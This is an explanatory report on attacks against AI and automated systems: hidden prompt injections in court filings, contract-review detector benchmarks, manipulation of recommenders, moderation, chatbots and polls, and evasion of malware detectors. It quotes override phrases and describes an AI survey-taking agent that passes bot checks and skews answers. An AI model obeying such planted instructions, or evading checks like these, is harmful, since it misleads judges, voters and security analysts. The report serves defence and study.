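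### The Parauapebas petition

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding a line of white text in a petition. They represented a worker claiming unpaid overtime and other money, in a case worth about R$842,500. The line told any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents, regardless of any other command.

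Accounts differ on whether software or the judge found the line. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, credits Galileu, a generative AI tool that helps judges and staff in Brazil's labour courts draft rulings. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, add that Galileu stopped the line before the model processed it. Sagin writes that the judge noticed something odd about the document and changed the font colour to reveal the line. Both accounts could be true, but it is unclear how much the software contributed. Sagin also says that, according to public documentation, Brazilian courts generally rely on human review and record-keeping rather than filters that clean incoming files.

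The instruction makes most sense as a message to an AI system drafting the defence, because it is the defendant who contests a petition. The judge may therefore not have been the main target. The defendant never responded to the lawsuit, so the instruction had no defence to weaken.

Brazil's code of civil procedure requires everyone in a case to act in good faith, and lets judges impose fines of up to 20% of the claim's value for conduct that offends the dignity of the court. The judge set the fine at 10%, about R$84,250, and reported the lawyers to the bar. According to Sagin, the judge held that filing the document was enough to complete the offence, whether or not any AI followed its instructions.

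The code normally leaves it to the bar association to punish lawyers. The judge reasoned that this exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent a client, and that sabotaging the court's systems is not representation. He fined the lawyers rather than the worker because only a lawyer controls what a petition contains. Sagin finds the argument sound, but it adds an exception to the general rule, and a higher court could read the rule more strictly.

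Other Brazilian judges have since punished similar conduct. In June, an appeal judge in the state of Paraíba refused an urgent request to suspend fines of R$32,800 against another lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice fined a defence lawyer R$5,000 in a case over the attacks of 8 January 2023 in Brasília. A technical note for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), classifies hidden prompts as a new form of bad-faith litigation.

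### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, filed a motion in his Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group. The motion contained instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reading it to agree with the motion and to reverse a clerk's earlier refusal. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the file on paper. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text. Elliott then hid jokes and a link to a SpongeBob video in later filings.

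Elliott said he was auditing the court. In an email quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, he argued that either no AI would read the instruction and nobody would ever find it, or an AI would read it and so reveal that the court was using one. He overlooked a third possibility, that a person would find it. An AI that obeyed the instruction would also have slanted its work in his favour, which an audit did not require.

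Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI that June. Ward (2026) explains in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* that the rule makes people who file documents responsible for verifying what their own AI tools produce. Its drafters did not anticipate that someone would try to manipulate another reader's tool. Spader therefore relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings and on the older duties of good faith and candour, which require people to be honest with the court.

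*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. Spader wrote that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one side approaches the judge without the other side's knowledge. He also cited the Parauapebas ruling, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. On this reasoning, a litigant owes honesty to the court and the other party, and deceiving their software deceives them too. The decision does not stop litigants from addressing an AI system in text that everyone can see.

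Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper. The judge considered this the narrowest measure that would reliably work, and it lets the lawsuit continue. Printing removes white text, but Elliott pointed out that faint grey text could survive printing and reappear when a clerk scans the page.

### Did the hidden instructions work?

Neither case gives any evidence that they did. In Parauapebas, someone or something caught the line and there was no defence for it to influence. In Connecticut, the court does not use AI to review filings. Both judges punished the attempt, so neither had to decide whether it could have succeeded. (Lee and Wood consider both cases less dangerous than a flaw in the legal assistant Vincent, which let hidden text display a fake login page.)

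404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked it to rule on it. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked, said it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. 404 Media ran the test only once and didn't try the motion without the hidden text for comparison, and the result shows little about the tools that a court or an opposing law firm might use.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because courts can punish only the attempts that someone notices. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the council that oversees Brazil's courts, warns that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has distorted it. Software that checks a model's output can catch a leaked password, or a phrase such as "I find for the claimant" in what should be a summary, but if the model leaves out a good argument, there is no specific text to detect. Human review can also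 fail in a busy court, because a judge who reads only the summary won't see what is missing.

The CNJ therefore recommends checking documents before the model receives them. Separate software should record the size, colour and position of the text, and set aside anything a normal reader could not see. The software should keep any suspicious passage as possible evidence, and the court should note it in the case file so that both sides know about it.

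### Eleven detectors and 1,193 contracts

Removing invisible text does not remove an instruction that the other side writes into an ordinary clause. Several companies offer small, cheap models to detect such instructions. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven of these models on 1,193 contracts. The researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company. Of the contracts, 683 are confidential and come from a working review service, and the other 510 come from public filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

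They ran the detectors on the unmodified contracts to measure false alarms. To measure detection, they inserted nine different attacks, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection. Each attack was meant to influence the answer to a question about the contract, such as whether it promises a measurable level of service. Some used stock phrases from attacks on chatbots or were made to look like system messages. Others read like contract clauses, and one resembled a note that a lawyer had forgotten to delete from a draft, which would give the sender an innocent explanation.

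The results for eight of the detectors, and for a simple comparison, were:

| Detector | False positive rate, confidential contracts | False positive rate, public contracts | Detection score, public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.56 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 0.59 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.65 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.52 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.89 |
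| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.80 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.66 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Five text rules | 0.3% | 0% | – |

The detection score measures how reliably a detector rated a contract as more suspicious after the researchers inserted an attack. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but only because it hardly ever raised any alarm.

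A firm that reviewed 1,000 honest contracts a month would get about 920 false alarms from DistilBERT and 150 from the Horizon Labs detector. Lawyers would soon stop reading the warnings. If the detector blocked the documents it flagged instead of warning about them, the firm could hardly use its AI reviewer.

The five rules flag a passage if it contains a phrase such as "disregard previous instructions". They caught two of the nine attacks (22%). When the researchers set each detector's threshold to allow a 1% false positive rate on the public contracts, the best detector caught 31.5%. None of the eleven detectors beat the rules on both false alarms and attacks caught. This is a poor result for the detectors, but the rules aren't a good defence either, because an attacker can get past them by choosing different words.

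### Why honest contracts set off the alarm

Part of the problem is length. Most of the detectors read a contract in chunks of 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and one suspicious chunk is enough to flag the whole document. If a detector wrongly flags a share q of chunks, and its errors are independent, its false positive rate for a contract of n chunks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The median contract in each collection had 13 chunks. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1% per chunk would flag about 12% of such contracts, and a rate of 5% would flag nearly half. In practice the errors are not independent, because some contracts look more suspicious than others throughout.

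Legal commands account for less of the rest than one might expect. Heimann and colleagues scored 504 sentences that combined different purposes, topics and styles. Changing "must" to "shall" made little difference to most detectors. Opening a sentence with "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" had a large effect only on ProtectAI v2, which scored that phrase about as suspicious as "Ignore all previous instructions". DistilBERT and deepset had the more basic fault of flagging almost any contract text once it was 16 to 24 tokens long, often before the end of the first sentence.

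Most of the detectors had learned to recognise the style of an attack on a chatbot. Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" sharply raised the score of every detector whose score had room to rise, whatever the rest of the sentence asked for. Seven of the eleven gave a lower score to a sentence that addressed an AI system than to one that addressed "you", though for some the difference was tiny. In a contract, addressing an AI system is the better clue to an attack. The Horizon Labs detector, trained on attacks in documents, had the best detection score but also reacted to harmless additions. It seems to have reacted more to the fact that a contract had been edited than to the hostility of the edit.

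The same dependence on style explains many of the missed attacks. When PIGuard received the attacks on their own, it recognised all four written in the style of chatbot attacks but only one of the five in legal or editorial language. The surrounding text also hid some of the attacks it could recognise. When those four were added to contracts that PIGuard had not previously flagged, it flagged only 54% of the contracts. For ProtectAI v1, which had recognised three of the four on their own, the figure was 2%.

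A firm can't safely choose a detector by testing it on one kind of clause, either. When Heimann and colleagues changed the subject of the attacks from service levels to confidentiality, the scores of three detectors moved by 0.13 to 0.40.

### Asking a language model to check

Heimann and colleagues also tested two general-purpose language models as detectors, Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, asking each whether a passage was aimed at an automated reader and what effect it would have. Opus got a perfect detection score on both collections and raised no false alarms. Haiku scored 0.98 on the confidential contracts and 0.97 on the public ones, with false positive rates of 1.67% and 5.00%.

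Haiku's main weakness was that it flagged about 80% of the contracts containing a harmless request for any AI reviewer to include the contract's effective date in its summary. This problem was solved by a two-stage screen in which Haiku read everything and Opus checked only the passages Haiku had flagged. On the confidential contracts, the combination caught 90% of the attacks, the same share as Haiku alone, with no false alarms, and it did not flag the harmless request. It cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything.

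These false positive rates probably rest on far fewer contracts than those of the eleven detectors. Haiku's rates match one and three contracts out of 60, and no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 would produce them. If Opus also screened only 60 contracts from each collection, its true rate could be as high as about 5% even though it raised no false alarms. The models still recognised attacks far better than the detectors did, but the study does not show that the models' false alarms are negligible.

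Heimann and colleagues have a commercial interest in showing that language models can review contracts safely. Their results on the public contracts are easier for outsiders to check, and the team released the attacks and the instructions it gave the models. None of the attacks was adapted to get past the two-stage screen. The study measured only whether a screen detected a planted clause, not how often such a clause would change a contract reviewer's answer.

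### False claims of authority

The researchers also wrote three clauses that contained no instruction, which makes them information injection rather than prompt injection. Two claimed that lawyers for both sides had already reviewed and settled the service-level terms. The third claimed that those terms were in a side letter, outside the scope of any review. An AI reviewer that relied on such a clause might report that there was nothing to check, even if the contract contained a detailed promise about service levels a few pages later.

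The specialised detectors were nearly useless against these claims. Two of them flagged everything. When each claim stood alone, only one of the other detectors recognised any, and it recognised just one of the three. When that claim was inside a contract, the detector flagged it 2% of the time, no more often than it flagged harmless text. The developers had built these detectors to find instructions rather than claims, but a firm that bought one might not realise that.

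The language models did better. But Opus used a narrower definition of manipulation than Haiku and caught fewer of the claims, so in the two-stage screen it would overrule some of Haiku's correct warnings.

The two court rulings are of little help with claims like these, because Elliott's offence was concealment and these clauses are in plain view. The other side's lawyers can read and dispute them, but a lawyer who relies on an AI summary may never do so.

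A reviewer can defeat a claim of prior approval by ignoring it and reading the service-level terms. Heimann and colleagues recommend a similar check for plain false statements, comparing each answer with the passage the model cites for it. This would expose a model that answered "no service levels" and cited only the claim that counsel had approved the contract. The check would not settle whether a side letter exists, because a contract written in good faith may refer to one in the same words. A lawyer would have to ask the other side for a copy.

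## Can political actors manipulate the systems that rank, moderate and answer?

Governments, parties and their supporters can try to manipulate four kinds of system that shape public debate. Each relies on a signal that outsiders supply:

| System | Signal | How an attacker fakes it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation system | Views, likes and comments | Accounts that imitate interested users |
| Moderation system | Users' reports, and patterns learned from past removals | Coordinated false reports |
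| Chatbot | Published text | Websites that spread false claims |
| Opinion survey | Answers that appear to come from people | Software that answers as a person would |

Pollsters use software to screen survey respondents, and attackers can now use AI to answer the questions, although a survey is not an AI system. In all four cases, an attack can reach the system without changing its output, and even a changed output may not change anyone's vote. Commentators often cite evidence that an attack reached a system as if it proved that the attack changed votes.

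### Fake engagement

A recommendation system such as TikTok's decides which videos each user sees next. Such systems typically estimate how likely a user is to react to a video, and rank videos by a weighted sum:

score = Σ (probability of a reaction × value of that reaction),

where the reactions include watching to the end, liking and commenting. The estimates depend partly on how earlier viewers behaved, so an attacker with enough fake accounts can raise them.

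Suppose a platform shows each new video to 500 users, then to another 10,000 if it gets at least 25 comments (5%). A video that 3% of people comment on would get 15 and go no further. Ten fake comments would carry it into the second round, where it would get about 300 genuine comments and need another 200 fake ones to stay at 5%. The number of fake comments needed grows with the audience, unless real viewers start to comment at a higher rate. A video that spreads widely may therefore have started with fake comments and then spread through real interest, which makes the effect of the fake comments hard to isolate.

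### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who wanted closer ties with Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. Polls had put him at about 5%, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. The Constitutional Court declined to annul the result on 2 December, but unanimously annulled the election four days later, after the authorities had declassified several intelligence notes. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) calls the ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history.

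According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the court said that Georgescu's campaign had used artificial intelligence, had broken electoral law by using opaque digital techniques, and had lacked transparency in its funding. As VSquare explains, the court treated the unequal competition between candidates as enough reason to annul the election. It therefore did not have to work out how many votes the campaign had changed.

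The intelligence services said that 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu had suddenly become active a few weeks before the vote (*Artificial intelligence and democracy*, 2025). They also pointed to Russian influence operations (Albert, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, 2024).

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December, citing "serious indications" of foreign interference. It is investigating whether TikTok managed the risks properly, not whether the election result was valid. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two subjects of the inquiry: coordinated or automated manipulation of the recommendation system, and TikTok's policies on political advertising. The inquiry was still open in February 2026, when a Commission spokesperson called the company "extremely cooperative", according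 to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026).

TikTok disputed the central claim. It told the Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, and that nobody had presented any, as quoted in a February 2026 US House Judiciary Committee report. TikTok did take steps to better detect and label political accounts, and announced a team of 120 experts for Romania's elections, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

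Romanian prosecutors later made a more detailed allegation, VSquare reports. They accuse Bogdan Peșchir of helping to finance more than 20,000 TikTok accounts, created in 2022 and 2023, that posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, or about 100 per account. No court has yet fully tested the claim, which concerns who paid for the accounts and does not settle whether Russia was involved.

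Some of the promotion came from real people. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) describes an investigation by the news outlet Snoop.ro, which suggests that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, paid for a campaign that ended up promoting him. In the campaign, some 130 influencers described the qualities of a good president. A detector of fake accounts would not have flagged these influencers.

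### Did TikTok change the result?

Whoever ran the accounts, their effect on TikTok's recommendations is less clear. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' attempts to get data from platforms, cites preliminary evidence that fake engagement made TikTok suggest searches about the candidate. TikTok holds the records that could confirm this.

DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) says that a network of channels on the messaging app Telegram helped Georgescu reach 1.4 billion views on TikTok. That is more than 70 views for every person in Romania, but the figure can count the same person more than once, and it doesn't show how many views the coordination caused.

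The evidence about votes is weaker still. The polling company INSCOP found that Georgescu did best in the age groups most active on TikTok, according to VSquare. This is consistent with TikTok winning him votes, but those groups may have favoured him for other reasons. The jump from 5% to 23% also exaggerates any late swing. EDMO notes that exit polls put him at only 16%, so pollsters were still missing many of his supporters after they had voted, when TikTok could no longer influence their choice.

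Georgescu officially finished about 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate. To put him in the run-off, manipulation would have had to bring him about one in six of his votes, or one in twelve if those voters would otherwise have chosen the third-placed candidate. An effect of that size is possible, but none of these inquiries measured it.

### False reports

An attacker can also try to get an opponent's speech removed instead of promoting their own. Platforms decide what to remove partly from users' reports and partly with classifiers trained on earlier decisions. An attacker can report an opponent's post from every account they control, even though they can't edit the post to make it look worse.

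Suppose the odds that a post breaks the rules are 1 to 10,000, and that viewers are 100 times as likely to report a post that breaks the rules as one that doesn't. If the software treats every report as independent evidence, then

odds after k reports = (1 / 10,000) × 100ᵏ.

One report raises the odds that the post breaks the rules to 1 to 100. Two reports make the odds even, and three make them 100 to 1. If the platform automatically hides posts at those odds, three people acting together can get a lawful post hidden. Software that recognised the three as a group and counted their reports as one would leave the post up. A real platform may require many more reports, but treating coordinated reports as independent has the same effect.

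A platform can give less weight to reports from users whose earlier reports were wrong, although an attacker can use new accounts. The platform can also have a person read a reported post before removing it. Careful review should protect lawful speech, but a post that disappears for three days before an election and then returns has missed most of its audience. If the reviewer wrongly upholds the reports, the post may also enter the classifier's training data as an example of a violation, which is a form of data poisoning.

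Meta, the owner of Facebook, said in its threat report of December 2021 that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government with hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints. Some members set up fake accounts that copied a target's name, then reported the target's real account as the fake. A reviewer who checked such a complaint would find two accounts for the same person and have to work out which was genuine.

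Those numbers are for complaints, so they don't show how many removals were wrongful. Outsiders can see that an account has disappeared but usually can't see which reports, if any, caused it. The evidence that political actors try mass reporting is therefore much better than the evidence on how often it succeeds.

### Publishing for chatbots

A chatbot can pick up a falsehood from its training data or, much faster, from a web page it finds while answering a question. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, a change that fast almost certainly came from web search rather than training. Nobody else had written about the subject, so there were no competing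 sources for the chatbots to find.

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to fill the web with political material of this kind. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers excluded the network from their training data, says the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Its sites mostly repeat Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

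Studies disagree about how well this tactic works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran tests from Manchester and Bern, putting 13 questions to four chatbots. UTS (2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The choice of questions probably explains some of the gap, and with only 13 of them, a different selection could have changed the second result considerably.

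Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published little. On this view, a chatbot cites a propaganda site because it finds nothing better, and the millions of other articles make little difference. But an attacker can create a void by inventing an event, since reputable outlets don't usually report that something hasn't happened. Propagandists can therefore exploit chatbots without flooding the web.

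Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this weak point with questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. However, an answer counted as repeating a claim even if it attributed it to the Russian defence ministry and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). Asked eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes said yes and sometimes said there was no evidence.

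The researchers also had Claude search with a list of 191 sites blocked. These sites then appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30 of 34. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but it suggests that a developer can remove the known propaganda sites from a chatbot's sources without removing their claims from its answers.

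Other tests from 2026 are somewhat more reassuring. The British think tank Demos gathered 3,000 answers from five models about stories from a sanctioned Russian influence operation. *AI Manipulation*, by Miller, who co-wrote the study, reports that 16.6% of the answers went along with the stories. Another 31% used the stories without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's summary (2026). flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that the study asked leading questions about invented stories, which shows that a chatbot may play along but not that Russia manipulated the sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, though some of the AI summaries above search results did worse.

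The intent to manipulate these systems, at least, is well documented. InternetUA reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through sites that look like Wikipedia, including about 200,000 pages for Germany. At least three sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them.

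None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 15% of registered US voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. That figure indicates the possible audience, but few of those voters will ask about an obscure Ukrainian village.

### Fake polls in real answers

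Fabricated polls can appear in AI answers about who is ahead in an election. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating its data. Innovating for the Public Good had been collecting answers from seven AI and search services on 63 competitive races, and it found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of 151,872 answers (about 0.6%), covering 15 races (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). Of 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 described the firm's poll as the most recent, and the group saw none that cast doubt on the pollster.

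The services mostly took Wedgewood's numbers from well-known sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin and RealClearPolling, and never cited Wedgewood's own website. A list of banned propaganda sites would not have helped, because the false information came through sources that deserved some trust. Copilot gave 298 of the answers and Gemini only 13.

### AI respondents

Wedgewood made up its results, but an attacker could also corrupt an honest pollster's survey by answering it many times. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to show that AI makes this practical. One part reads the survey page and enters the answers, with human-like typing speed, mouse movements and spelling mistakes. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses answers that fit an invented identity and its own earlier answers.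 As an 88-year-old grandmother, for example, it reports having children but spending no time at their sports matches.

Westwood gave the program 20 standard questions designed to catch inattentive people and bots, 300 times each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 attempts (99.8%). Some researchers also set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of these. Adding one instruction to favour the Republicans raised their candidate's share in a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38% to 97%. The program still reported the party affiliation of its invented identity.

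Very few such respondents could reverse a close poll. If n real people give the leader an advantage of L, and k fake respondents all choose the rival, then

new lead = (nL − k) / (n + k).

Fake respondents who all back the trailing candidate erase a lead once their number equals the sample size multiplied by the lead, so 16 are enough to erase a one-point lead among 1,600 people. Westwood calculated that, in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have reversed the lead. Pushing the false lead outside the poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

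These numbers depend on how close the race was. Sixteen dishonest people could also do the same damage as 16 programs. Westwood did not insert respondents into a real poll, and he acknowledges that an attacker must also get accounts onto a pollster's panel and that the pollster must then select them. If a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts on the panel to expect 16 in the sample.

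In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. They say he did not show that a program can last for months on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour. They also criticise him for withholding his code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

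### How many are there?

Two studies have tried to count AI survey respondents, with very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It classified 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated, and at most 1% everywhere else. The automated respondents on Mechanical Turk gave poor answers, so they looked more like older bots than language models. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which had correctly sorted 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not released the detector. The detector might also miss a program designed to evade it.

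*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The platforms and tests differed, and some who failed may have been people who asked a chatbot for help. Such help also spoils the data, but it is a different problem from one attacker controlling hundreds of respondents.

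Ordinary dishonesty is already common. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of screening 11,114 respondents to a survey that the Pew Research Center ran in November 2024. One sign of a bogus respondent is answering yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions:

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Share of the rest who said yes to 10 or more |
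|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Questions about impossible experiences | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial screening service | 48% | 2% |
| Matching names to voter records | 64% | 12% |

Matching names made the data worse because it removed many honest people who didn't want to give their address and kept some bogus respondents whose details matched a real voter. Asking about impossible experiences, such as a visit to the International Space Station, worked well against people who click yes to everything. It would probably do little against Westwood's program, which never claimed to have visited the Moon or been elected president.

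All three methods also slightly worsened the survey's overestimate of Democratic support, because bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, and their false answers had partly offset another error. The bogus respondents wanted the reward for completing the survey. Neither Mercer's study nor the two counts of AI respondents identified a political actor trying to change a poll's result.

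The most reliable protection is for pollsters to select respondents at random instead of letting people sign themselves up. The Pew Research Center recruits its regular panel this way, allows each member one account, and sends them fewer than two surveys a month on average. A member could still ask a chatbot for the answers, but nobody can join many times over. Westwood agrees that polls based on random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune. Many cheaper online polls still let anyone sign up, and on subjects that few pollsters cover, one corrupted survey may be the only one available.

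## Can attackers get past AI that detects malware, phishing and impostors?

Security software always has opponents, because everything it is meant to catch is the work of someone who wants to go unnoticed, whereas it is often unclear whether anyone is attacking a chatbot or a poll. Unlike card thieves, writers of malware (software written to spy, steal or do damage) can also practise. They can install a security product on their own computers and try one version after another, as long as the product doesn't report the attempts to its maker. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes one such operation, which generated Windows programs and tested them using nearly 80 modules.

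### What the attacker can change

An altered program is useless to a criminal unless it still works. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) notes that an altered file may be valid but fail to start, or may start but no longer do any harm. A phishing page, which imitates a real website to collect passwords or card numbers, must still look convincing and send the victim's data to the criminal.

As with payments, an attacker may find a list of features that the model accepts but be unable to build a real program that has them. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. An attacker can usually change a feature from 0 to 1 by adding code, but changing one from 1 to 0 may mean removing the code that does the damage. For example, if malware makes money by texting premium-rate numbers, its author can't remove the permission to send texts.

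Additions are also easier to automate. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), ordinary tools can add sections to a finished program, but removing the system functions it imports requires the source code. A criminal who rents malware may not have the source code.

Suppose a detector adds up a weight wᵢ for each feature a program has, and blocks the program if the total is too high. An attacker who can only add features can lower the total by at most

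Σ |wᵢ|, over the features with negative weights that the program lacks.

If no feature had a negative weight, adding features to malware could never help it evade the detector. But developers have a good reason to give harmless-looking features negative weights, because this stops the detector from blocking legitimate software.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber exploited this kind of credit in Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. They found that the model was strongly biased towards one popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Ashkenazy and Zini added pieces of text from the game's main program to the end of malicious files. This left the harmful code unchanged but shifted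 the score enough for most of the files to pass.

TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the researchers got all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 past Cylance, along with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85% and says that Cylance's own tests found 50%. Cylance also disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as "universal". The attack took little skill, since nobody had to rewrite the malware.

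Cylance issued a patch within three days of learning about the problem. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the attack that used video-game text but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" still allowed other attacks. It inferred this from research on neural networks in other fields and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

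### Seven detectors for Android apps

McFadden and colleagues have since trained seven Android malware detectors from the research literature on 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. The detectors included simple linear models, a random forest and several neural networks. The researchers used three methods of turning an app into features, one with 379 features and the others with at least 10,000.

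The attacker in this study sees only the detector's verdict, "malicious" or "harmless", and may submit each app up to 20 times. He can add fragments of code taken from harmless apps, but can't remove anything. A program trained by reinforcement learning decides which fragment to add next and when to submit the result. It learns on a substitute detector, which the researchers trained on different apps from those used to train the real one.

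When the substitute was the same type as the real detector, 96.6% of the malicious apps got through, after an average of 3.6 submissions. Across all 1,764 pairings of substitute and real detector, including ones that differed in type, features and year, 78.8% got through. The test used only malicious apps that every detector had caught in their original form.

Much of this success came from the changes available to the attacker rather than from choosing cleverly among them. An attacker who picked fragments at random still got 59.4% of the apps through. The main exception was a detector called DRMD. With a matching substitute, random additions beat it only 16.8% of the time, but the trained attacker beat it 90.2% of the time. A company that tested DRMD only with random additions would have greatly overestimated its security.

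The researchers calculated each fragment's effect on the features from what they already knew about it, rather than building and running every altered app. Some of the apps might have failed on a real phone, though adding self-contained code is fairly safe. The detectors also judged apps without running them, so the results don't show how an attacker would do against software that watches an app's behaviour. Many malware authors would not need an attack at all, since McFadden and colleagues report that 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022 was misclassified.

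Retraining the detectors on altered malware cut the attack success rate to below 17%, even for an attacker with full access to the model. The protection weakened when the attacker had fragments that the defender had not used in training, and a real defender can't know in advance which fragments an attacker will have.

### Text written for an AI analyst

Security teams also ask language models to read suspicious code and explain what it does. The model receives the analyst's question and the code in one stream, so a malware author can try prompt injection. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 samples of such malware that the security group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author added a comment for AI readers claiming that the script only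 generated prime numbers. Nine other scripts, from at least four sources, later contained the same comment word for word.

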